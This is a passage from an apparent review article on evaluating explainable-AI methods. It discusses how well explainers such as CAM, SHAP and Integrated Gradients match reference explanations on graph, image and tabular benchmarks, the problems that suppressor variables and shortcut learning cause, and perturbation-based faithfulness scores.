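They trained three networks on each dataset. In all three, each node starts with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' lists. The network then adds up the final lists and classifies the graph from the total. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) and GraphConv (GC) are convolutional, so each round of updates has its own learned weights. The Graph Echo State Network (GESN) is recursive, so it repeats the same update many times. Its update weights are random, and training adjusts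 only the final classifier. The best version of each network classified every graph correctly, including the 20% held back for testing.

One of the explainers, CAM, uses the fact that the network's score for a class is a sum over nodes,

$$\text{score} = \sum_v \theta \cdot h_v,$$

where $h_v$ is the final list of numbers for node $v$ and $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights. CAM reports each node's term as its importance. The team scored an explanation by the probability that a random node inside the reference gets a higher importance than a random node outside it. A perfect explanation scores 1, and random numbers score about 0.5.

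| Dataset | Reference | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | Motif | 0.806 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid | Degree | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | Motif | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| BA2Motif | Degree | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | Motif | 0.696 | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| GridHouse | Degree | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.900 |
| HouseColors | Motif | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.996 |

CAM's explanations of GESN are perfect on three datasets when scored against the degree reference, but a researcher who had only the official motif reference would conclude that they are bad. CAM's score for explaining GC on BA2grid falls from 1.000 with the motif reference to 0.731 with the degree reference. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule and that the convolutional networks tended to detect the motifs instead.

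### Do the networks really use different rules?

This conclusion depends on the explanations that the benchmark is supposed to test. The team inferred each network's rule from the reference that its explanations matched. This assumes that the explainer is faithful, so the blame problem arises here too.

HouseColors offers some support, because CAM scores 0.994 for GESN on that dataset, so it doesn't always fail on recursive networks. The comparison with the other datasets is imperfect, because nodes in HouseColors have informative colours, while nodes in the others all start with the same uninformative features.

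Integrated Gradients supports a different conclusion. On GridHouse, it scores 1.0 against the degree reference for both GIN and GC, compared with 0.834 and 0.823 against the motifs. Its scores for these two networks are higher against the degree reference in five of six cases. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the explainer, since gradients tend to favour nodes with many links when the features carry no information. If so, the high Integrated Gradients scores for GESN, between 0.987 and 1.0, are weak evidence that GESN uses the degree rule. The main evidence is then from CAM, and even CAM scores GC higher against the degree reference than against the motifs on BA2Motif.

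The team also tried GNNExplainer, an explainer designed for graph networks, but set it aside as unreliable because most of its scores for agreement with the motif reference were close to those of random numbers. They made that decision before they had looked for a second rule.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, provides better evidence. They varied the number of layers, which is the number of update rounds in a convolutional network, and kept the configurations with an average accuracy above 90%. On BA2Motif, CAM's average scores changed as follows.

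| Layers | GIN, motif | GIN, degree | GC, motif | GC, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

For the one-layer networks, the rule can be derived from the architecture without an explainer. All nodes start with the same features, so after one round a node's features depend only on how many neighbours it has. The network's score must therefore take the form $\sum_v g(d_v)$ for some learned function $g$, and the network can distinguish a house from a cycle only through the degrees of the nodes. CAM reports exactly the terms $g(d_v)$, so its explanation is an accurate breakdown of the score. Although the model is also accurate, the benchmark gives this explanation only 0.78 against the official reference on BA2Motif, and 0.79 and 0.76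 on the other two datasets.

This argument doesn't cover deeper networks or GESN, whose nodes receive information from further away. For these, the rule is still an inference from CAM. If the inference is right, the rule a network uses doesn't depend only on its architecture. Among two-layer GINs on BA2Motif, explanations matched the degree reference better when the network's weights were small, and the motif reference better when they were larger.

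Neither paper reports an independent check that tests the networks on graphs where the two rules give different answers. Researchers could create such graphs by replacing two links, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its degree, but if one of the original links belongs to a house, the house disappears. A network that uses only degrees must give the same output, while one that detects houses should change its answer. Researchers could make similar swaps outside the house as a control, since a network may also react to graphs unlike those it was trained on. For the opposite test, they could add a link to a graph with a cycle, which can raise the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house.

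Researchers can also train a network to have a known bias. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which the experimenter controls how often each motif appears with a particular type of base graph. When the two are strongly linked, a network trained on the data can learn to rely on the base graph, and a good explainer should show that reliance.

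### Other weaknesses of graph benchmarks

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) had already identified several ways graph benchmarks can produce misleading evaluations of explainers in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises their list in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

A network may learn to recognise only one of two motifs and choose the other class by default. An explainer then can't find the second motif, because the network doesn't use it. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) observed this on BA2Motif in *DT+GNN*, where they converted a graph network into small decision trees to read its rule directly. The network had learned to recognise houses and chose the cycle class whenever it didn't find one.

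A network may also need only part of a motif. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) studied a dataset in which a network has to identify a node's position in a house motif: top, shoulder or bottom (*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*). For shoulder nodes, they gave the network different parts of the surrounding graph. It was nearly always right when given the full house, only the triangle or only the square, with similarly low uncertainty in each case. An explanation that names only the triangle may therefore be complete, but it loses points for omitting the rest of the house. They propose testing many candidate motifs on the trained network and using the best one as the reference, which would make the reference model-derived.

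Some reference explanations are so easy to find that an explainer can score well without examining the trained network. In *GraphFramEx*, a comparison of explainers for node classification, personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks. It ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the target node visits them, so its ranking depends only on the graph and the choice of target.

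The last item on the list concerns poorly trained networks, which may not have learned to use the motif. Requiring high accuracy may not solve this, as the three networks with perfect accuracy in the 2024 experiment show. Chaszczewicz also describes a comparison by Antonio Longa and others in which explainers worked well on some graph architectures and failed on others. Differences between explainers and architectures could produce this result, but so could differences in the rules the networks use.

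The scoring method can add further errors. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer scored 0.98 for shoulder nodes on the measure Fontanesi and colleagues later used, but only 0.51 on one based on precision and recall. An explainer can score high on the first measure just by ranking irrelevant links low, because most links in the surrounding graph are irrelevant. The problem should be milder in the 2024 experiment, where a house makes up about 5 of 25 nodes.

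Himmelhuber and colleagues also criticise cutting each explanation down to the number of links in the known motif, because this uses information from the ground truth. GNNExplainer recovered 51% of the reference links for shoulder nodes when it kept six links and 82% when it kept 20. After the cut, the explanation no longer led to the network's original prediction in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer and 39% for another explainer, CF-GNNExplainer.

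*GraphXAI*, a benchmark library, was partly a response to these problems. Its developers, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, state that a reference is the wrong standard if the network relies on something else. They provide a generator meant to give each prediction only one valid reference, and for other datasets they allow several. An explanation's accuracy is then its best match with any reference in the set $\zeta$:

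$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{M \in \zeta} J(M, M^p).$$

$M^p$ is the explanation being scored, and $J$ is intersection over union. In one dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, carbon rings with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group are valid explanations.

This removes the penalty for a faithful explainer if the network's rule is on the list. But if a molecule contains both groups, an explainer that always names NO₂ still gets a perfect score for a network that uses only NH₂. The list can also be incomplete, as the official references for BA2Motif omitted the degree rule. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues add a separate faithfulness score that needs no reference. It compares the network's original output with its output when only the features named in the explanation are kept.

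More recent graph benchmarks still use single reference explanations. In *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that perfectly accurate networks can rely on valid explanations other than the reference. They build 15 datasets from real molecules by finding a pattern that occurs in only one class and discarding the molecules that don't fit. Standard graph networks can learn these patterns but won't necessarily do so, since something else may also separate the classes. Each class has at most one reference motif, a limitation the team plans to address.

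### How much explanations vary among equally accurate models

The graph experiments compare networks with two known rules. On real data, researchers rarely know the possible rules, but they can measure how much explanations differ across a Rashomon set. Spieker and colleagues measured this for their driving models, of which 100 were made of decision trees and 32 were graph networks. They used scenes in which people had marked the objects relevant to the driver. For each scene, they used SHAP to rank more than 40 features, such as the distance between two objects, by their importance to each model.

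They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all models give the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. For $m$ models, $W$ can be converted into the average rank correlation between pairs:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}.$$

This gives about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the graph networks, so one graph network's ranking of the features is almost no help in predicting another's.

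Some of these models may have predicted different actions. When Spieker and colleagues considered only correct predictions, $W$ rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. The increase for the graph networks may come from comparing fewer models in each scene, which raises $W$ even when rankings are random. Random rankings from $m$ models give an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.03 for 32 models but 0.14 for seven.

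Spieker and colleagues found more agreement on which features were the most important, with kappa values of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 is meant to indicate chance agreement. These values may overstate the agreement, because the version of kappa they cite assumes that models would agree half the time by chance on whether a feature is important. If each model picked one of 42 features at random as important, any two models would agree that nearly all the others were unimportant, and kappa would be 0.91. With five random features each, it would be 0.58.

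Some of this variation may come from SHAP's random sampling and not from the models, and Spieker and colleagues did not measure how much. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* does measure variation over five random runs, although it doesn't compare models in a Rashomon set. To separate the two sources, researchers could run the explainer several times on each model. Suppose that the explanation from run $r$ on model $m$ is

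$$e_{m,r} = \mu + a_m + b_{m,r},$$

where $\mu$ is the average explanation, $a_m$ is the model's own deviation from it, and $b_{m,r}$ is independent random error. If the two deviations have variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the average squared distance between explanations is $2\sigma_b^2$ for two runs on one model and $2\sigma_a^2 + 2\sigma_b^2$ for runs on different models. The difference, $2\sigma_a^2$, is the part that repeated runs can't explain.

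Repeated runs reveal only random error. An explainer that is consistently biased towards certain features will give similar results each time and may still exaggerate or hide the differences between models. In the 2024 graph experiment, CAM matched the motif reference better for GIN on GridHouse, while Integrated Gradients matched the degree reference perfectly. Both were applied to the same network, so this difference came entirely from the explainers.

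## When is comparison with a reference still justified?

A shared reference can still be useful if the explanation is supposed to describe the data, or if every accurate model has to use the features in the reference. Otherwise, it is a poor test of explainers when equally accurate models can work in different ways. Researchers can instead measure a separate reference on each model.

### Explaining the data

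Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people usually want to learn something about the world from an explanation. A radiologist told that a cancer diagnosis was based on one patch of tissue will check whether that patch looks cancerous. A geneticist hopes that the genes a model relies on are related to the disease. Both assume that an important feature is statistically associated with the target, which is the quantity the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property, under which an explainer should give importance to a feature only if it is associated with the target.

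Many explainers fail this requirement because of suppressor variables. A suppressor contains no information about the target, but a model can use it to remove noise from a feature that does. Suppose the target is $s$ and the model receives two features,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $d$ is noise unrelated to $s$. Feature 2 is useless on its own, and feature 1 gives only a noisy prediction. The best model subtracts one from the other and recovers the target exactly:

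$$x_1 - x_2 = s + d - d = s.$$

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease raises the level of a marker in the body. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

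A model-based reference for this linear model includes both features because both have non-zero coefficients. The data-based reference that Wilming and colleagues prefer includes only feature 1, because feature 2 has no association with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example and treats any credit given to feature 2 as an error.

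By that standard, most popular explainers make the error. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for these explainers' output in a slightly more general version of the example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give importance to the suppressor. In the simple version, the gradient is $(1, -1)$. If both features average zero, SHAP gives $x_1$ and $-x_2$. For a case with $s = 1$ and $d = 0.8$, these values are 1.8 and −0.8. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor can have the larger coefficient. If feature 2 recorded $d/3$, the best model would multiply it by −3.

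The explainers that correctly give the suppressor zero all use the correlations in the data. One of them, Pattern, reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which here is $\text{Var}(s)$ for feature 1 and zero for feature 2. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applied this calculation to a 400-by-400 grid of brain connections. The researchers wanted to know which connections were related to behaviour, and their regression weights could not show this.

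### Different questions about the same model

Haufe and colleagues accept that several kinds of explanation can be correct, depending on what someone needs to know. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a model-based answer, because without feature 2 the output becomes the noisy $s + d$. A physician who worries that a model relies on something medically irrelevant also needs to know how each feature relates to the disease.

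A regulator checking a hiring model for sex discrimination has a harder problem, because a model that gives sex a non-zero weight may be exploiting a link between sex and work performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. Suppose that interview scores reflect ability $s$ plus a bonus or penalty $d$ that interviewers give according to sex, and that feature 2 records $d$. The table compares a model that subtracts $d$ from the interview score with one that uses the score alone.

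| | Subtracts feature 2 | Uses feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $s$ | $s + d$ |
| Coefficients | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Covariance of each feature with the output | $(\text{Var}(s),\ 0)$ | $(\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(d),\ \text{Var}(d))$ |
| Features associated with the target | 1 | 1 |

The first model uses sex but its output is unrelated to sex, whereas the second ignores sex and passes on the interviewers' bias. A regulator who banned the first because of its coefficient would make hiring less fair. The covariances reveal the bias, and the coefficients reveal which inputs each model needs. The data-based reference in the last row is the same for both models, so it can't distinguish them.

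This matters even if the two models are equally accurate. Suppose that $s$ is 1 for good applicants and −1 for bad ones, that $d$ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and that each model accepts anyone with a positive output. Both models then classify every applicant correctly. If a fault in the database sets feature 2 to the value 2 for everyone, the first model rejects every applicant, while the second works as before. An explainer that gave feature 2 no importance would score perfectly against the data-based reference but would not reveal this risk.

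A data-based reference is a fair test of an explanation that claims to describe the data. But if an explanation claims to describe the model, a low score may mean only that the model uses a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues don't extend their defence of comparison with a reference to human annotations, because models may use patterns that no human has noticed. They prefer synthetic data with known associations, such as real brain scans with artificial lesions added.

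Testing features one at a time can also miss important facts about the data. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the target is 1 if exactly one lands heads. The coins together determine the target, but neither alone is associated with it, so an explainer with the statistical association property could not call either important. Haufe and colleagues list discovering interactions between genes as one purpose of explanations, and genes can interact in this way. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear example and left interactions for later work. They also note that a real suppressor may contain a trace of the signal, in which case it is unclear how much importance it should get.

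### Datasets that force a known solution

A shared reference can also fairly test faithfulness if every accurate model has to use the features in that reference. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify ordinary datasets to guarantee this.

They first weaken the link between the original features and the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then have an expected accuracy of at most

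$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips, so the original features are useless for predicting them. The researchers then add a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image in the positive class. Any model whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using the watermark.

A model can also exceed the limit by luck on a small test set, with a probability given by the binomial distribution. With 200 test images and $r = 0.5$, a model that ignores the watermark has less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of reaching 95%. With $r = 0.9$, it has about one chance in five of reaching 92%, so that result would be weak evidence that a model uses the watermark.

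The reference has to cover every place where an added feature could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image from the empty space at the top, and a correct explanation may highlight that space. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all regions their changes could affect, and they expect almost all the importance to fall inside it.

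They tested five explainers on photographs of easily confused bird species. They added watermarks, blurred the edges of images, darkened the centre, or shifted the colours or added noise in a stripe. They trained 100 networks with random labels, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best on these, but on average it put only 69% of the importance inside the region, which covered 40% of the image. No explainer was consistently close to 100%. The explainers often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

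In another experiment, the team assigned random labels to beer reviews and changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks exceeded 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using these words. Their attention mechanism gave each word a weight, and some researchers read such weights as explanations. Over 11 training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer in this way before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it.

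### How hidden shortcuts defeat the design

The guarantee fails if a model can succeed on the dataset in another way. Zhou and colleagues checked Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo forests. They found that a network trained on those images was also highly accurate when shown only the animal. This weakens the earlier result, because a reference that gives the animal no importance may have been wrong for that network. Cutting out the animal doesn't fix this, since the dog-shaped hole still shows that the image contained a dog. The graph benchmarks had a similar flaw, since adding a motif also changed the average degree.

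Zhou and colleagues don't consider that suppressors can undermine their reference too. When they darken the centre of positive images, a network has to distinguish a darkened photograph from a photograph of a dark scene. Comparing the centre with the edges can help, even though the edges alone carry no information about the label. A correct explanation would then give the edges some importance, so expecting all of it to fall inside the darkened region would be too strict. The watermark is a safer test because a network can recognise the text directly.

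Even a sound design hides some differences between models. The watermark consists of the white letters "IMG" and four black digits, so one network may detect the letters and another the digits. Explanations of both can score perfectly against the same region. An explainer that always marks that region, regardless of the model, also gets a perfect score, like the one that always marked the dog.

Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ above 0.5, which let networks choose between the added feature and the original image, so there was no single correct answer. They calculated that under Shapley values, the added feature should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the importance in a perfectly accurate network. At $r = 0.8$, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. The test therefore becomes less demanding as models become freer to differ.

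Another way to remove the choice is to require the right answer on every possible input. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, describe earlier work by Tritscher and others, who trained networks on logical formulas such as "A and B" until they reached 100% accuracy. Two networks that give the right answer for every combination of true and false are the same function on those inputs, so scoring both against one reference can't hide any difference between them there. If the networks represent true and false as 1 and 0, they may still differ at values such as 0.5, and some explainers use the model's behaviour there. Most real tasks have too many possible inputs to test a model on all of them.

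### References measured on the model

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure the reference on the trained network itself. They generate pictures of cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To find out how much the beak matters for a prediction, they draw the same picture without the beak and record how much the network's score for that species falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who extended the method in 2026, write the reference for part $S_j$ as

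$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for the original picture and $f(x \setminus S_j)$ is its output without the part. If removing the tail lowers the score from 9 to 4 and removing the beak lowers it from 9 to 8, the tail has an importance of 5 and the beak 1.

An ordinary network has not been trained on pictures of birds without beaks and may react unpredictably to them, so Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of the 50,000 training pictures. An incomplete bird can match several species, and they trained the network to give all matching species the same probability. Pictures with missing parts are therefore similar to the network's training data.

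The central objection to shared references doesn't apply to this method, because its formula includes the model and so gives each network its own reference. If one network recognises a species by its tail and another by its wings, removing the tail has a large effect on the first and little on the second. A faithful explainer can therefore score well on both. If one accepts the effect of removing a part as the definition of importance, there is also no gap between the reference and how the model works. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since the reference describes what it does even when it is wrong.

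Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explainers. For each picture, they computed the rank correlation between the parts' importance in the explanation and their importance in the reference. They then rescaled the average so that perfect agreement scores 1 and random rankings would score 0.5.

| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
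| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and RISE hides random areas of the picture and measures the output. The three networks have different architectures, but all are at least 98% accurate. A score of 0.59 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.18. The best explainer depends on the network, which is a reason not to choose one based on a single model.

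The team also tested explanations against a reference that depends only on the species, not on the network. It lists the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species, and an explanation gets credit for its best match. A version of Integrated Gradients that uses absolute values scored 0.95 on this test for ResNet-50, but only 0.53 when the reference came from the network. The two tests use different measures, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The method found enough parts to identify the bird, but its ranking of the parts was almost unrelated to their effect on the network.

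### Extending the method to other data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the method to three types of data. For binary images, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species that could be told apart by shape. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from a central point, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. They removed parts from the original picture and then traced the outline again. For tabular data, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the class depended on whether

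$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

exceeded 0.6. Here the intervention lowered a feature by one step.

They tested nine explainers, although not all of them on every type of data. Their main measure, similarity, is $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$. It compares how the explanation and the reference distribute importance, and a perfect match scores 1.

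| Explainer | Binary images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

KernelSHAP is a common sampling-based version of SHAP, and T-SHAP is a version for time series. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an input with its response to a baseline input, and LORE derives rules from the model's behaviour near the input.

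The differences on images are small compared with the variation between pictures, which had a standard deviation above 0.4 for each of the three best explainers. The ranking also depends on the measure, since LIME came last on similarity but first on how well an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. On that second measure, LIME scored 0.932 and plain gradients scored 0.500, which is no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the picture into segments, which helps it find the bird but not identify which parts of the bird matter.

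### The choice of intervention

The score of 0.980 for plain gradients on tabular data looks like a clear win, but it follows almost directly from the choice of intervention. The reference is the effect of lowering a feature by only 0.01, which is almost proportional to the gradient. For a smooth model,

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

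Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead compared the input with a baseline of zero. To see how much this matters, suppose a model outputs the weighted sum of sines above and receives the input $(0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$. The two interventions divide the importance as follows.

| Intervention | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by 0.01 | 24% | 51% | 25% |
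| Set the feature to zero | 65% | 23% | 12% |

Feature 1 contributes the most to the sum, but the sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small change there has little effect. Both rows describe the same model correctly, yet an explanation that exactly matched the second row would have a similarity of only 0.58 with the first. The three explainers with a baseline of zero averaged between 0.60 and 0.64 in the experiment, so much of their apparent error may come from measuring a different quantity.

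Removing one part at a time can also give odd results when one part's effect depends on another. Suppose a network recognises a species if it detects the right beak or the right tail, and the bird has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the reference gives both an importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each part acts separately, which may be false for a real network.

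Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use a different reference for logical formulas, the degree of responsibility. An input's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing that input affects the result. In the example with the beak and the tail, $k$ is 1 for each part, so each has a responsibility of one half. The table compares this reference with two others for a formula with two inputs, both true.

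| Reference | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing one input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value, with false as the baseline | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

All three are derived from the model, and none is wrong. But an explainer that computes one of them will tend to do well when that same quantity is the reference. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also introduced B-ReX, an explainer that approximates responsibility, and it came closer to the responsibility reference than any other method they tested. Amiri and colleagues' loan benchmark had a similar bias because its reference was produced using LIME's own final regression. A fair comparison would use several interventions and report which explainers do well under each.

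Both bird benchmarks depend on synthetic data, because researchers can't remove a part from a real photograph without inventing what was behind it. Hesse et al. and Miró-Nicolau et al. therefore recommend using such benchmarks alongside tests on real data. An explainer that fails on a simple cartoon has a problem worth investigating, but one that succeeds may still fail on a medical scan.

Training on incomplete birds also reduces the differences between networks that a model-derived reference is meant to capture. If a bird without its tail matches four species, a network should give each a probability of 0.25, so removing the tail should lower the probability of the original species from 1 to 0.25. Networks that learned this task perfectly would all have the same reference when measured in probabilities. Real networks learn it imperfectly, so their references can still differ, but probably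 by less than those of networks trained only on complete birds.

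## Does changing the inputs an explanation names give a better test?

Hesse and colleagues built their reference by removing each part of a bird in turn, then compared explanations with it. Perturbation tests, the most often proposed alternative, need no reference. The researcher alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model relies on those features, the output should change a lot, while altering the remaining features should change it little.

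### Five perturbation tests

Write $s(x)$ for the model's output for the class it predicts, and $S$ for the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues make noisy copies $x'$ of the input by adding small random numbers from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to some of the features. Both of their scores are the average change in output,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert s(x) - s(x') \rvert.$$

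The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds the noise to the features in $S$, and a high score is good. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to all the other features, and a low score is good. Agarwal and colleagues compute both for every $k$ and report the area under the curve.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language tasks, delete words instead of adding noise. Their explanations are sets of words, $R$, that supposedly led to the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when those words are missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

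$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. DeYoung and colleagues offered both measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

These four scores use an explanation only to choose features. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses the sizes of its numbers. If someone subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, the explanation $e$ implies that the output will fall by $e \cdot I$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

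$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(e \cdot I - (s(x) - s(x - I))\big)^2\right].$$

For a small example, take two models that estimate the probability that a loan applicant will repay, based on income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$A: \; 0.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.5 + 0.1x_1 + 0.3x_2.$$

An applicant with a value of 1 for both features gets 0.9 from either model. The explanation $(0.3, 0.1)$ is accurate for A but wrong for B. In the table, $k$ is 1, removing a feature means setting it to zero, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and infidelity is averaged over removing each feature alone.

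| Test | Better score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | Higher | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| PGU | Lower | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 0.04 |

Without income, model A's output falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but model B's falls only to 0.8. The applicant and the explanation are the same, but all five scores are worse for B because every formula contains the model's output. A shared reference would have given the explanation the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues list PGI and PGU as satisfying both local contextualization and model relativism, but object that these scores favour certain explainers and depend on unrealistic inputs.

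### An explainer for every score

The argument about favoured explainers starts from explanations as forecasts. If an explanation of model $m$ at input $x$ is $e$, its forecast for a nearby input $n$ is $m(x) + e \cdot (n - x)$. A test can measure how badly these forecasts miss over a neighbourhood $N_x$ of artificial inputs around $x$:

$$\ell(e) = \sum_{n \in N_x} F\big(m(n),\; m(x) + e \cdot (n - x)\big),$$

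where $F$ is a penalty for error. Now define a new explainer that returns whichever numbers make this total smallest:

$$e'(x) = \arg\min_e \sum_{n \in N_x} F\big(m(n),\; m(x) + e \cdot (n - x)\big).$$

By construction, no explainer can beat it on this test. Rawal and colleagues point out that with squared error as the penalty, familiar explainers are special cases. A neighbourhood of Gaussian noise gives LIME, and shrinking that noise towards zero gives the gradient. Replacing features with their dataset averages, in every combination and with suitable weights, gives SHAP.

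A one-feature example shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Let $m(x) = x^3$, with an input of 1 and a feature average of 0. The gradient at the input is 3. Fitting a line through the model's output at 1 under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a slope of $3 + 3\sigma^2$, or 6 when $\sigma = 1$. Replacing the feature with its average lowers the output by 1 over a distance of 1, so the slope is 1.

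In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) had already worked out a fuller version. They proved that eight popular explainers all fit a linear model to the original model, and differ only in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in what the linear model has to match.

| Neighbourhood of the input | What the linear model matches | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added | Outputs | C-LIME |
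| Gaussian noise added | Gradients | SmoothGrad |
| Gaussian noise shrinking to zero | Gradients | Plain gradients |
| All features multiplied by one random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| The same, with numbers close to 1 | Gradients | Gradient × Input |
| Random features removed, with more weight near the input | Outputs | LIME |
| Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs | KernelSHAP |
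| Single features singled out in turn | Outputs | Occlusion |

In this scheme, combining Gaussian noise with squared error gives C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The original LIME switches features on and off instead. Rawal and colleagues' shorter list does not clearly distinguish the two.

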